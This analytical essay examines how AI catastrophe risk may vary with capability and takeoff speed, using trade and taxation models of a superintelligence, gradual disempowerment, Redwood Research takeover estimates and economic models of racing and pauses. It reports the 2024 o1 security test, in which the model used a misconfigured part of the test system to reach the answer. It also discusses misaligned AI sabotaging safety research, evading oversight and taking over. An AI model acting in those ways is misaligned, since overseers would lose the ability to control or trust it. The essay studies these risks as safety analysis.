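Comparative advantage determines who should do which job to maximise output, but it does not guarantee that the pay will be enough to live on, as *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the example of horses, which people sent to glue factories after cars arrived. Feeding a horse enough to keep it alive is not always profitable. He also notes that Native Americans' labour was not necessarily worth more to Europeans than the land they lived on.

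*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* argues that the theory of comparative advantage doesn't apply to horses, because they could never refuse to work for their owners. In David Ricardo's original example, England and Portugal trade cloth and wine, and each can refuse to trade and live on its own resources. Any trade therefore leaves both at least as well off as they would be without it. If a dictator of England conquered Portugal, he would still want to assign the work efficiently, but how the Portuguese fared would depend on his wishes. The theory implies that Europeans could gain from peaceful trade with Native Americans, but they could perhaps gain even more by taking the land, and a conqueror may be able to take the labour as well.

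An AI that could win a war with few losses may still profit from trade, but trade will prevent an attack only if it is worth more to the AI than taking what people have. This is a strong objection to relying on trade with such an AI. Salib and Goldstein answer that an attack would bring the AI heavy losses and end future trade. Their answer works while people can still do serious damage, but becomes much weaker once they can't.

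Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, accepts that a superintelligence could take whatever it liked and asks how much it would choose to take. The AI in the model gives no weight to human welfare and wants zinc, which people produce. It can take all the zinc at once, or tax people and leave them enough to make production worthwhile. Suppose taking everything brings in 100 now but only 10 in each later period, because people who have lost everything produce little, while a tax brings in 40 every period. The tax is at least as good for the AI if it values zinc in each period at least two-thirds as much as zinc in the period before.

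Thompson expects a superintelligence to be that patient, since a digital system has no natural lifespan. It would then behave as a "rational autocrat" that taxes people instead of plundering them. It might even promise to limit what it takes, if the promise encouraged people to produce more. Likewise, a patient slave owner would provide food, healthcare and education if that raised output. So in this model, an AI has a selfish reason to keep people alive, but they would still have lost control of their future.

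Thompson's model also assumes that the AI gains more each period from the tax than it would after taking everything. If the AI could use the land, energy and materials itself and make 50 a period instead of 10, it would do better by taking everything, however patient it was. The more it cared about the future, the larger the advantage would be. Thompson expects human output to remain valuable because of comparative advantage, so the difficulty about horses remains.

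In another version, the AI has only one chance to take anything. People can respond by producing just enough to live on, which leaves little to steal. If the AI wants more, it has to pay in advance. For example, if a trade would be worth 10 to the AI on delivery and ignoring people would be worth 8, it will pay in advance as long as the delay reduces the trade's value by no more than a fifth. The threat to stop work can substitute for a court or an army, but it doesn't work against an AI that doesn't need people's labor.

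Thompson concludes that the very worst outcome requires a short-sighted AI that people can neither punish nor escape. A patient AI that people could not punish or escape might also take everything if human labour was worth less to it than the resources people use.

### Would other AIs protect people?

People could escape one AI by moving to another's territory. In Thompson's model, several superintelligences each control an area, and people can move some of their production between them. If one AI takes too much, people shift production to its rivals, so each AI has a reason to take less.

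Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, also argues that having many AIs could protect humans. If AIs need stable property rights among themselves, none of them will want seizing property to become normal, because each could be the next victim. They may therefore leave human property alone even when they could easily take it. In the AXRP podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Assadi says that Salib and Goldstein's proposal relies on AIs still wanting to employ humans. His own argument could work even if human labour were worthless.

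The weak point is that AIs might agree to respect one another's property but not humans'. European states often recognized each other's property while taking land from people elsewhere. Whether AIs would worry about such an exception depends on whether taking from people makes them look like a threat to each other. AIs could also end up with nearly everything without seizing it. A reader of Salib and Goldstein asked whether sufficiently capable AIs with property rights would soon own all the property through ordinary business.

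Competition between AIs could also make things worse for people. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, considers AIs racing one another to build up industry. If sparing people took a large share of any one AI's resources, and the AIs could not agree to share the burden, each might decide that it could not give up that much. Rival AIs therefore protect people only if people have something to offer or the AIs can coordinate.

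People could instead try to keep up with AI. Salib and Goldstein suggest investing in defensive technology and in skills that complement AI, and they mention brain-computer interfaces that could improve human thinking. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), calls it unrealistic to augment humans to compete with superintelligences. If that is right, such measures can only extend the period in which people are strong enough to bargain.

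### Would it leave people alone?

A far stronger AI might have no interest in people. Humans ignore plankton, mostly just avoid jellyfish, and have never tried to wipe out most of the species they affect. But people have destroyed many rainforest species without meaning them any harm, because they wanted the land. An indifferent AI could destroy humans the same way. *But why would the AI kill us?* points out that living things contain a lot of energy, which an AI could use.

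Earth is such a small part of the solar system that an AI far stronger than humanity could spare it and lose very little, but this is hopeful only if the AI has a reason to spare it. Yudkowsky calculates that Earth receives less than half a billionth of the Sun's light, so an AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could leave a gap for Earth and lose only that fraction of the light. He compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, a businessman then worth $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it, but he has no reason to hand it over unless he wants to.

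Redwood Research agrees that sparing people would take very few of an AI's resources, but draws a more hopeful conclusion. It estimates the share at well below a billionth of what AIs could eventually reach, so even a very weak wish to keep people alive might be enough. It guesses that a misaligned AI that took over would probably have at least that much motivation, either because it cared slightly or because someone else, such as an alien civilization, would reward it for sparing people. One commenter on the post gave no more than a 10 to 15 percent chance that such an AI would care even a little, and nobody can test either guess today.

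Leaving room for humanity would take the largest share of an AI's resources just after it gained the upper hand. At the population density of Bangladesh, everyone alive would need about 4 percent of Earth's land. Giving up that much land would be a substantial loss to an AI that controls only Earth, but a trivial one to an AI that has spread across the solar system. An impatient AI might not be willing to wait until it had spread that far.

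Redwood Research guesses that if misaligned AI took over, about half of the people now alive would die on average, with about a 25 percent chance of human extinction. It also expects weaker AIs to kill a larger share of people during a takeover, because they would have more trouble securing their position without mass killing. Deaths from the takeover itself could therefore fall as AI grew stronger, even as the takeover became more certain to succeed. But people would lose power in all of these cases, even if everyone survived.

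### Losing control without a fight

People might also lose control even if AI never tried to seize it. Governments and companies pay attention to ordinary people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI did most of the work and generated most tax revenue, leaders would have less reason to listen to people, and strikes would put little pressure on employers. Researchers call this process gradual disempowerment.

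Each step toward handing decisions to AI could look sensible to the people who took it. A company that left decisions to slower, less capable human managers would lose business to one that let AI make them. A government might let AI draft its laws and run its agencies because the results were better. People could object at any point, but by the time the combined effect was clear, they might depend on AI for food, information and security. They might also lack the money or influence to change course.

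This could happen even if no AI wanted power. The systems could do exactly what their owners asked while competition among the owners reduced everyone else's influence. But institutions might keep serving people's interests because of constitutions, habit or the wishes of those in charge. Voters can decide to tax AI and share the proceeds, as long as their votes still count. The argument shows that one important source of pressure would weaken, but leaves open whether the others would fail.

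Gradual disempowerment complicates the idea that risk peaks when AI and humanity are about equally capable, because it depends on how much of society's work AI does. It could begin while AI still had little chance of winning a war, and a graph of the chance of fighting would not show it. If people had already handed over most of what they controlled by the time AI became far stronger, it would have little left to fight them for.

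### Why the danger might fall again

The most promising argument that risk will fall is that people may learn to build AI whose goals match their own. Research on this problem, called alignment, could advance a great deal before the strongest systems exist. On this argument, the most dangerous period comes after AI passes human level, when it is mildly to moderately superintelligent.

Systems about as capable as people would have few routes to a worldwide catastrophe. It would be hard for them to build independent power, or to hide the enormous computing resources needed to run a leading AI laboratory of their own. A misaligned system could hide inside an existing company and steer its work, but the company would control the machines and could look for interference.

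Moderately superintelligent systems would have more ways to do damage, and safety work might not have kept up. AI would by then be automating many kinds of research, but work on making AI more capable may be easier to automate than safety work. Researchers can often measure gains in capability with a test score, while it is harder to score whether a system will be safe in situations that nobody has tried. For a time, AI could therefore improve much faster than people's ability to control it.

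Much stronger AI could close that gap. It could do good research in almost any field, including alignment, and people could learn from their experience with dangerous systems. The risks might also be clear enough for companies and governments to agree on expensive precautions. The first safe designs might need constant checking, but later ones might be built in a way that keeps them safe without it.

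This is a better argument for a peak than the claim that strong AI doesn't need to fight, because it gives a reason to expect good terms of peace. But it describes a world that has already survived the middle period. The danger from each new system could fall even if most of the total risk came earlier. A completely new way of building AI could also make old safety methods obsolete.

### Why it might keep rising

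Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* gives three reasons to expect misalignment risk to keep rising as AI becomes more capable. More capable systems may do more of their reasoning in forms that people cannot read, which makes it harder to notice and correct a system that is working against its developers. Companies will give these systems more freedom and check less of their work, because doing so will be productive. More capable systems will also be more likely to succeed if they try to escape control or take power.

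These effects multiply one another, so the risk could rise steeply. Redwood Research guesses how dangerous AI would be at three stages if companies made no special effort to deal with hidden misalignment. It considers AI that triples the speed of AI research about as bad as a 0.25 percent chance of takeover. The figure rises to about 5 percent when AI makes research ten times as fast, and to 25 percent when AI is just capable of doing the research without people. The exact values are very uncertain, but the sharp increase between stages is clear.

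This series stops well short of AI that is far stronger than humanity, so it does not show whether the curve later levels off or falls. It also leaves out the special efforts that the argument for falling risk depends on. Both arguments could be right, because the danger from a given level of neglect could keep rising while better methods made neglect less likely.

Yudkowsky gives another reason to expect stronger systems to want more. He thinks that when companies train AI to solve hard problems, they also train it to be persistent. His example is a 2024 security test of OpenAI's o1 model, in which the program o1 was supposed to break into had failed to start. The model found a badly configured part of the test system, used it to start a new copy of the program, and made that copy return the answer. He argues that if a company's AI were content to sit in the woods with one solar panel, the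 company would call it a failure and build another AI.

The test is good evidence that training can produce persistence within a task, but much weaker evidence that a system would want to use all the Sun's energy. Yudkowsky's point about competition is more convincing, because one ambitious system among many modest ones could be enough, unless the others were able and willing to stop it.

### Whether the strongest AI is aligned

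The two sides disagree mainly about whether AI that powerful will be aligned by the time it exists. Those who expect the risk to fall think alignment methods will mature before the strongest systems arrive. Yudkowsky thinks they won't and wants an international treaty to stop the development of superintelligence. Arguments about trade, taxation and sunlight are mostly about how people would fare if the methods failed.

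Suppose, for illustration, that a far stronger AI would bring catastrophe 90 percent of the time if it was misaligned, and 5 percent of the time if it was aligned, mainly through gradual disempowerment. The total risk would be below the 10 percent in the table for parity only if the chance of misalignment was less than about 6 percent. If trade, or a slight concern for people, reduced the 90 percent to 50 percent, the chance of misalignment would still have to be less than about 11 percent. Even a large improvement in how misaligned AI treats people would therefore raise this limit by only about 5 percentage points.

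Alignment also has to mean more than obedience to an owner. A perfectly obedient system could help one person or government dominate everyone else, or help many competing owners make the public irrelevant. The 5 percent figure applies only if people have largely avoided these outcomes too.

The AI systems that come just before the strongest ones may do much of the work that determines whether the strongest are aligned. If those earlier systems are honest and competent, they could find and fix problems that people would miss. But Redwood Research lists careful sabotage of safety research among the things more capable misaligned systems could do while a company was still using them as intended. People could then end up with AI far stronger than humanity and alignment methods that looked mature but did not work.

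## How the speed of AI progress changes the curve

The speed of AI progress affects whether people learn to align AI before the strongest systems arrive, because it determines how much time they have. It also determines how long the world stays at each level of capability, and so how much each level adds to the total risk.

### State risk and step risk

Nick Bostrom distinguished two kinds of danger in *Superintelligence* (2014). State risk grows with the time spent at a capability level, because a system in use for longer has more chances to turn against its developers. Step risk comes from each advance to a higher level, because nobody yet knows how the new system will behave. The philosopher Toby Ord calls step risk "transition risk" (Binder, 2021, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*). Slower progress increases state risk. It doesn't change step risk unless haste makes each step more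 dangerous, in which case slowing down reduces it.

The cumulative hazard, H, is the hazard at each level multiplied by the time spent there, summed over all levels, plus the step risk. The chance of getting through any short interval is 1 minus the hazard in that interval, and multiplying these chances over many very short intervals gives e^(−H). The chance of catastrophe is therefore 1 − e^(−H). When H is small, this probability is close to H, so an H of 0.12 gives about 11 percent. The gap widens as H grows because a probability cannot exceed 1, and an H of 2 gives 86 percent.

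The figures in this example are invented. The hazard is highest in the middle, and each of the two advances contributes half of the step risk.

| | Hazard per month | Months | Contribution to H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low capability | 0.1% | 24 | 0.024 |
| Middle | 1% | 12 | 0.120 |
| High capability | 0.3% | 24 | 0.072 |
| The two advances (step risk) | | | 0.150 |
| Total | | 60 | 0.366 |

An H of 0.366 gives about a 31 percent chance of catastrophe. The middle is by far the most dangerous level, but it accounts for only a third of the total, and the two advances together account for more. If the world stayed at the high level, the risk there of 0.3 percent a month would add up to as much as the middle's contribution in 40 months, and six times as much in 20 years.

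If AI went through all three levels four times as fast, the state risk would fall from 0.216 to 0.054. With the step risk unchanged, the chance of catastrophe would be about 18 percent. If the faster pace tripled the step risk, the chance of catastrophe would be about 40 percent. The two speeds would be equally dangerous if the faster one slightly more than doubled the step risk.

### When faster progress lowers the total

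In *Existential Risk and Growth*, the economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) study this trade-off for technology in general. They conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. Stopping is not safe if dangerous technology already exists, because a world that stood still would face the same hazard every year, and a catastrophe would eventually become almost certain. Long-term survival is possible only if the hazard falls towards zero.

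Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), an earlier version of the same paper, gives the mathematics. If the hazard depends only on the level of technology, doubling the speed of progress halves the time spent at each level, and so halves the cumulative hazard from that level. For step risk, the effect depends on how the risk changes with speed. Suppose the step risk per month is proportional to the speed of progress raised to some power. If that power is 1, doubling the speed doubles the monthly risk for half as long, so the total stays the same. Faster progress lowers the total if the power is below 1 and raises it if the power is above 1.

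In the example, going four times as fast triples the step risk, which corresponds to a power of about 1.8. The total risk is then lowest at about 1.4 times the original speed, but it is still just under 30 percent, so choosing the best speed barely reduces it. At half speed, the total risk would be about 40 percent, much the same as at four times the speed. A newer version of the paper, which 2PML's *Strategy* (2026) quotes, states more generally that the safest growth rate can be finite when haste adds to step risk, but is positive as long as there is any state risk.

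Trammell and Aschenbrenner also expect wealth to help reduce the risk. A richer society sacrifices less of what it values when it spends on safety, and it has more to lose in a catastrophe. In their model, the hazard can rise at first and then fall as people spend more on protection, even if each new technology is inherently more dangerous than the last. Speed has a modest benefit in one simulation, where jumping ten years ahead raises the chance of long-term survival from about 65 percent to just under 66 percent.

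These results assume that progress speeds up in every field, so they do not make a case for speeding up AI alone. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety measures improve over time at a pace that does not depend on how fast dangerous technology advances. Speeding up only the dangerous technology can then reduce the chance of long-term survival to zero. AI could resemble this example if companies accelerate capability work and safety work cannot keep up.

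### A model of the months around human level

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, adds safety research to the calculation. The model follows a leading company from the first AI that fully automates software engineering to one that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Capability, F, runs from 0 at the first milestone to 1 at the second, and grows at the rate

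dF/dt = φ(F) × √(xK)

K is the company's computing power, which doubles every six months, and x is the share that goes to capability research, which is one half at full speed. Because of the square root, quadrupling the computing power for research only doubles the pace. φ(F) measures how productive research is when the company can use a model of capability F to do it, and it rises tenfold between the two milestones.

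Safety knowledge, S, grows at the rate

dS/dt = σ × y(s)

Here s is the share of computing power that goes to safety research, which is 5 percent at full speed, and σ is how much people learn per month at that share. Extra computing power has diminishing returns, so moving all of it into safety research would make learning only about 2.7 times as fast.

The monthly hazard is

[h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

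The first term in the brackets is state risk, which depends only on how capable the current model is. The second is step risk, which depends on how fast capability is growing. Safety knowledge reduces both by the same proportion. At full speed, each month of safety research removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard.

In Gan's main scenario, a company going at full speed takes 18 months to get from one milestone to the other, with a 75 percent chance that humans irreversibly lose control of AI on the way. Because progress accelerates, the second half of capability growth takes only about three months, but it carries three quarters of the cumulative hazard. The monthly hazard rises about 250-fold over the whole period, because by the end each unit of capability gained is about nine times as dangerous as at the start and the company is gaining those units about 28 times as fast.

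Gan assumes that the hazard rises, choosing a curve that puts three quarters of the danger in the second half, and then fits the curve's height to the 75 percent. That figure and the 18 months come from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals that gives both "for the sake of example". Gan also cites lower estimates, including the forecasting group Samotsvety's 25 percent for misaligned AI taking over by 2100 and medians of 5 to 10 percent in surveys of AI researchers.

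Gan's main scenario also assumes that the danger ends once AI outperforms the top experts, for example because a system still under human control could help align its successors. The hazard therefore rises until that point and then disappears, so the model cannot show where risk peaks. It is more useful for working out how speed and safety research interact if the hazard does rise in this way.

Much of the acceleration comes from AI doing AI research. Gan's equations imply that if research stayed as productive as it was at the first milestone, the same period would last 30 months instead of 18, and the second half of capability growth would take about nine months instead of three. If better AI greatly speeds up research, people would therefore have the least time when, on Gan's assumptions, the danger is greatest.

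### Why companies might go faster than they want to

AI companies don't choose a speed with everyone's safety in mind. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed gives a firm a better chance of being first to AGI, while safety makes a disaster less likely but delays AGI's arrival. In their model, when the industry's resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a disaster.

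If enough firms compete, they keep racing even though AGI has a negative expected value for them. UChicago Harris (2026) reports Dziuda's explanation that a disaster would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well compete and hope to win. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it can also make AGI safer when there are few firms, because they spend part of the increase on safety. Limiting computing power could therefore make AGI less safe in an industry with only a few competitors.

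Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates that three racing companies might take 18 months to get through the same period, compared with 69 months under a common rule chosen to serve their joint interests. By the same estimate, the slower pace would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 4 percent. The rule ignores harm to people outside the companies, so they would choose to slow down this much for their own sake if each could be sure the others would too. A company that slowed down alone would achieve much less, because its rivals would slow only part of the way.

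The 18-month figure is again an input, since Gan sets the strength of competition to produce it. The 69-month figure is a result, but it depends heavily on safety research staying productive. If research keeps reducing the hazard by 8.3 percent a month, another 51 months would cut the final model's hazard about 80-fold. If the easiest problems are solved first, researchers would learn less in the fifth year than in the first, and the safest timeline would probably be shorter than 69 months.

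In September 2026 six leading AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no limit on the speed of AI progress. Gan argues that it would therefore not slow the race, although the audits could still reduce the risk at a given speed.

### How fast takeoff might be

Takeoff speed is how long AI takes to go from roughly human level to far beyond it. Nobody has seen this happen, so every estimate depends on models and on trends in weaker systems. The 18-month figure covers only the part of takeoff that ends when AI outperforms the top experts. The AI Futures Project says it is highly uncertain about takeoff speed, and Gan repeats some of the analysis with periods from nine to 36 months.

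Forecasts of when AGI will arrive are more common, and Sarma and colleagues find that they have moved earlier in expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power. The markets and models now centre on the 2030s. When their review appeared in early 2026, some forecasters, including leaders of AI companies, expected AGI within one to four years. An early arrival does not imply a fast takeoff, because AI could reach human level in 2030 and then improve slowly for a decade. Almost none of the field's forecasts have reached their target dates, so nobody knows which methods to trust.

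Sarma and colleagues think the best warning of rapid gains would be how much AI speeds up AI research. They suggest abandoning the assumptions behind slow forecasts if AI can complete several-week software projects on its own, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research. OpenAI's figure of 46 percent for its agents looks close to the second threshold, but it covers only short research tasks, not all of a laboratory's work.

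Some evidence points to rapid progress. The computing power used to train machine-learning models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s, according to research that Gan cites. AI also went from failing at nearly all freelance projects to succeeding at a large share of them within about a year. In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called in a letter for the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to the think tank IFP. The letter shows that many insiders take the risk of a fast takeoff seriously, but it doesn't measure how fast AI is progressing.

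AI could gain capability quickly but power slowly, because factories, power stations and weapons take time to build or hand over. An AI might surpass every expert within months but remain about as powerful as humanity for years. Conversely, its power could rise suddenly if a long period of modest progress ended with a breakthrough in hacking.

### Four ways through the middle

The table compares four trajectories using the invented hazards from the start of the section. "Slow and steady" is the original example. "Fast" is the version with four times the speed and triple the step risk. The jump skips the middle and also triples the step risk, while the plateau keeps AI in the middle for five years. In the last column, safety research halves all later hazard every year, starting when AI leaves the low level.

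| Trajectory | Months in the middle | Chance of catastrophe without safety research | Chance with safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow and steady | 12 | 31% | 22% |
| Fast | 3 | 40% | 37% |
| Jump past parity | 0 | 42% | 40% |
| Plateau near parity | 60 | 57% | 24% |

Safety research makes the most difference to the plateau and hardly any to the jump. The table treats the hazard at each level as fixed, but speed could also change the hazard by affecting how uncertain the two sides are about who would win and how strong the motive for preventive war is. Suppose that p rises from 0.3 to 0.7 while AI is in the middle, and that people need three months to revise their estimate of p or renegotiate a deal. If war would destroy a fifth of everything, peace can become impossible when the two sides disagree about p by more than 0.25, or when they expect p to rise by more than 0.25 before the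 next deal.

On the slow and steady path, p rises by about 0.10 in three months. Old estimates become slightly wrong, but not by enough to cause a war, and each new deal has to cover only a small shift in power. The preventive motive may still grow if people expect p to keep rising for years whatever they do. Safety researchers have a year to study AI near parity, which at Gan's rate would let them remove about 64 percent of later hazard.

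On the fast path, the same rise takes three months. People who rely on a three-month-old estimate could be wrong by 0.40, which is enough for disagreement over who would win to lead to war. A shift of that size also gives them a strong reason to attack first, though they would have little time to notice it and agree on what to do. If they could not act in time, a fast takeoff might cause fewer preventive wars than a slightly slower one, but it would not make AI any safer. Three months of safety research at Gan's rate would remove only 23 percent of later hazard.

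A jump past parity avoids the time in the middle, which in the example removes 0.12 of cumulative hazard. The jump is therefore safer than the slow path only if it raises the step risk by less than 0.12 (a factor of less than 1.8). The preventive motive is very strong just before the jump, but only if someone sees it coming. Afterwards, people who don't realize it has happened may judge the new system by the old one's abilities, which could lead them into a war they are likely to lose. They would also have had no chance to study AI near parity or learn from its smaller failures. If the danger is greatest when AI is somewhat stronger than people, a jump past parity could land at that point.

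A plateau gives each side time to learn what the other can do, so disagreement over p should shrink unless they work hard to hide their strength. The preventive motive should also weaken if p stops rising. But p could keep rising if people gave the same AI control of more factories and networks, and people who expected progress to resume soon would still have a reason to attack while they could.

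Whether a plateau near parity is good depends on how dangerous the level after it is. If the hazard were 1 percent a month at the high level and 0.3 percent in the middle, the plateau path would have about a 14 percent chance of catastrophe with safety research, against 20 percent for the slow and steady path. With the original hazards, which peak at parity, the plateau is slightly more dangerous than the slow path.

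### Where a pause would help

The same reasoning applies to a deliberate pause. Gan gives a simple test for a short one, assuming that development afterwards continues at the pace it would have had. Let m be the rate at which safety research reduces later hazard, A the cumulative hazard still ahead, and w the monthly hazard of standing still. Another month is worth taking if

m × A > w

At the end of the low level in the invented example, w is 0.001 and A is 0.342, so a month's research is worthwhile if it removes at least 0.3 percent of later hazard. At the end of the middle level, w is 0.01 and A has fallen to 0.147, so the research has to remove about 7 percent. The best place to pause is therefore just before a dangerous stretch, and the worst is in the middle of one when a safer stretch follows. This is hard to apply in practice because nobody knows exactly where the dangerous stretch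 begins.

In Gan's scenario, a month's pause at the start prevents about 0.12 of cumulative hazard and adds only 0.002, because the first model is fairly safe. The benefit shrinks as AI advances, and after about month 16 a pause does more harm than good, because the current model is by then very dangerous and little development remains. A 12-month pause at the start would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent if the company moved its capability research into safety during the pause and then followed its original timetable a year late.

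The AI Futures Project takes nearly the opposite view. It thinks slowing down matters most late in the takeoff, when smarter AI can help with alignment and going too fast is riskier. Gan tests part of this argument by letting the productivity of safety research triple as AI improves. That alone does not change the best time to start a 12-month pause. But if half of what people learn from early models also stops being useful for later ones, the best time moves to about month nine. Waiting until then lowers the risk only slightly, to 27 percent, compared with 30 percent for an immediate pause.

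Gan assumes that the danger disappears once AI outperforms the top experts, which also favours an early pause. If AI remains dangerous after that, there is more danger left for late research to reduce, so a late slowdown can be worthwhile. This part of the disagreement therefore depends on whether AI becomes safe soon after it passes human level, which nobody knows.

Delay can also increase the risk if safety research achieves nothing. In Gan's scenario, limiting capability research so that the period lasts 30 months would then add about 5 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe. Making companies do their research with older models would add about 17 points, because it slows progress most near the end of the period, when every extra month is dangerous.

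The effect of a pause also depends on how fast AI advances afterwards. Chips and better algorithms may keep accumulating during the pause, so AI could advance very quickly when development resumes. In Gan's model, this catch-up can reduce risk because the company moves through the dangerous levels faster. A 12-month pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 5 percentage points, even if safety research is useless. But the model assumes that going faster does not raise the total step risk. If haste makes each step more dangerous, catching up could cancel the benefit or make the pause harmful. A company could avoid this by resuming at its original pace. After a year its computing power would have quadrupled, so it could keep that pace with an eighth of its computers instead of half, and use most of the rest for safety.

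Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, also favours a pause late in development, but a short one. He expects only moderate progress on safety before AGI exists, because researchers cannot yet study the systems that matter most. Once those systems are ready but not yet in wide use, he expects very rapid progress for weeks or months and fairly rapid progress for about another year, followed by a long slowdown. In many of the cases he considers, the best plan is to reach this point quickly, then wait months or a few years before deploying the systems. A reason to keep the pause short would be that, as he warns, near-AGI systems could make the world more dangerous during the wait, for example by helping people build biological weapons or by raising the stakes enough to trigger a major war.

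Bostrom bases his recommendation on what would be best for people alive today, about 170,000 of whom die every day, so it does not show which pace carries the least risk of catastrophe. In his simplest calculation, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, so launching it immediately would raise their life expectancy even if it carried a 97 percent chance of killing everyone. Someone who also cared about future generations would accept a much longer delay to reduce the risk. But the point about when safety research is most productive doesn't depend on this way of valuing lives.

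Bostrom also lists ways a pause could go wrong. If it came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse to pause again when it mattered. Work could move to less careful companies or countries, or into secret military programmes. A pause would also prolong people's exposure to the dangers of existing AI, some of which a more advanced system might have helped reduce.

An international pause on AI development may become harder to maintain the longer it lasts. In Gan (2026), *Agreements Have a Clock*, two countries agree to stop, but either could continue in secret. Their computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that cheated would need less and less time to reach the level at which the other had stopped. A country six months behind would need 12 months to catch up if it cheated at the start of the pause, but fewer than six if it cheated after two years.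 The other country would have less time to respond, and both would have to spend more on monitoring. In Gan's main example, the agreement is no longer worth its cost to both sides after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to about 32 months.

These dates depend on invented payoffs, but the same problem would affect any long pause that let computing power keep growing. The AI Futures Project has proposed that the United States and China pause for five years, from 2035 to 2040, with AI at the level of top human experts. This would keep AI near human level for much longer than the 18 months in the group's full-speed example. The pause would need cheap, reliable monitoring to last, and enough progress on safety to justify keeping AI near human level for so long.
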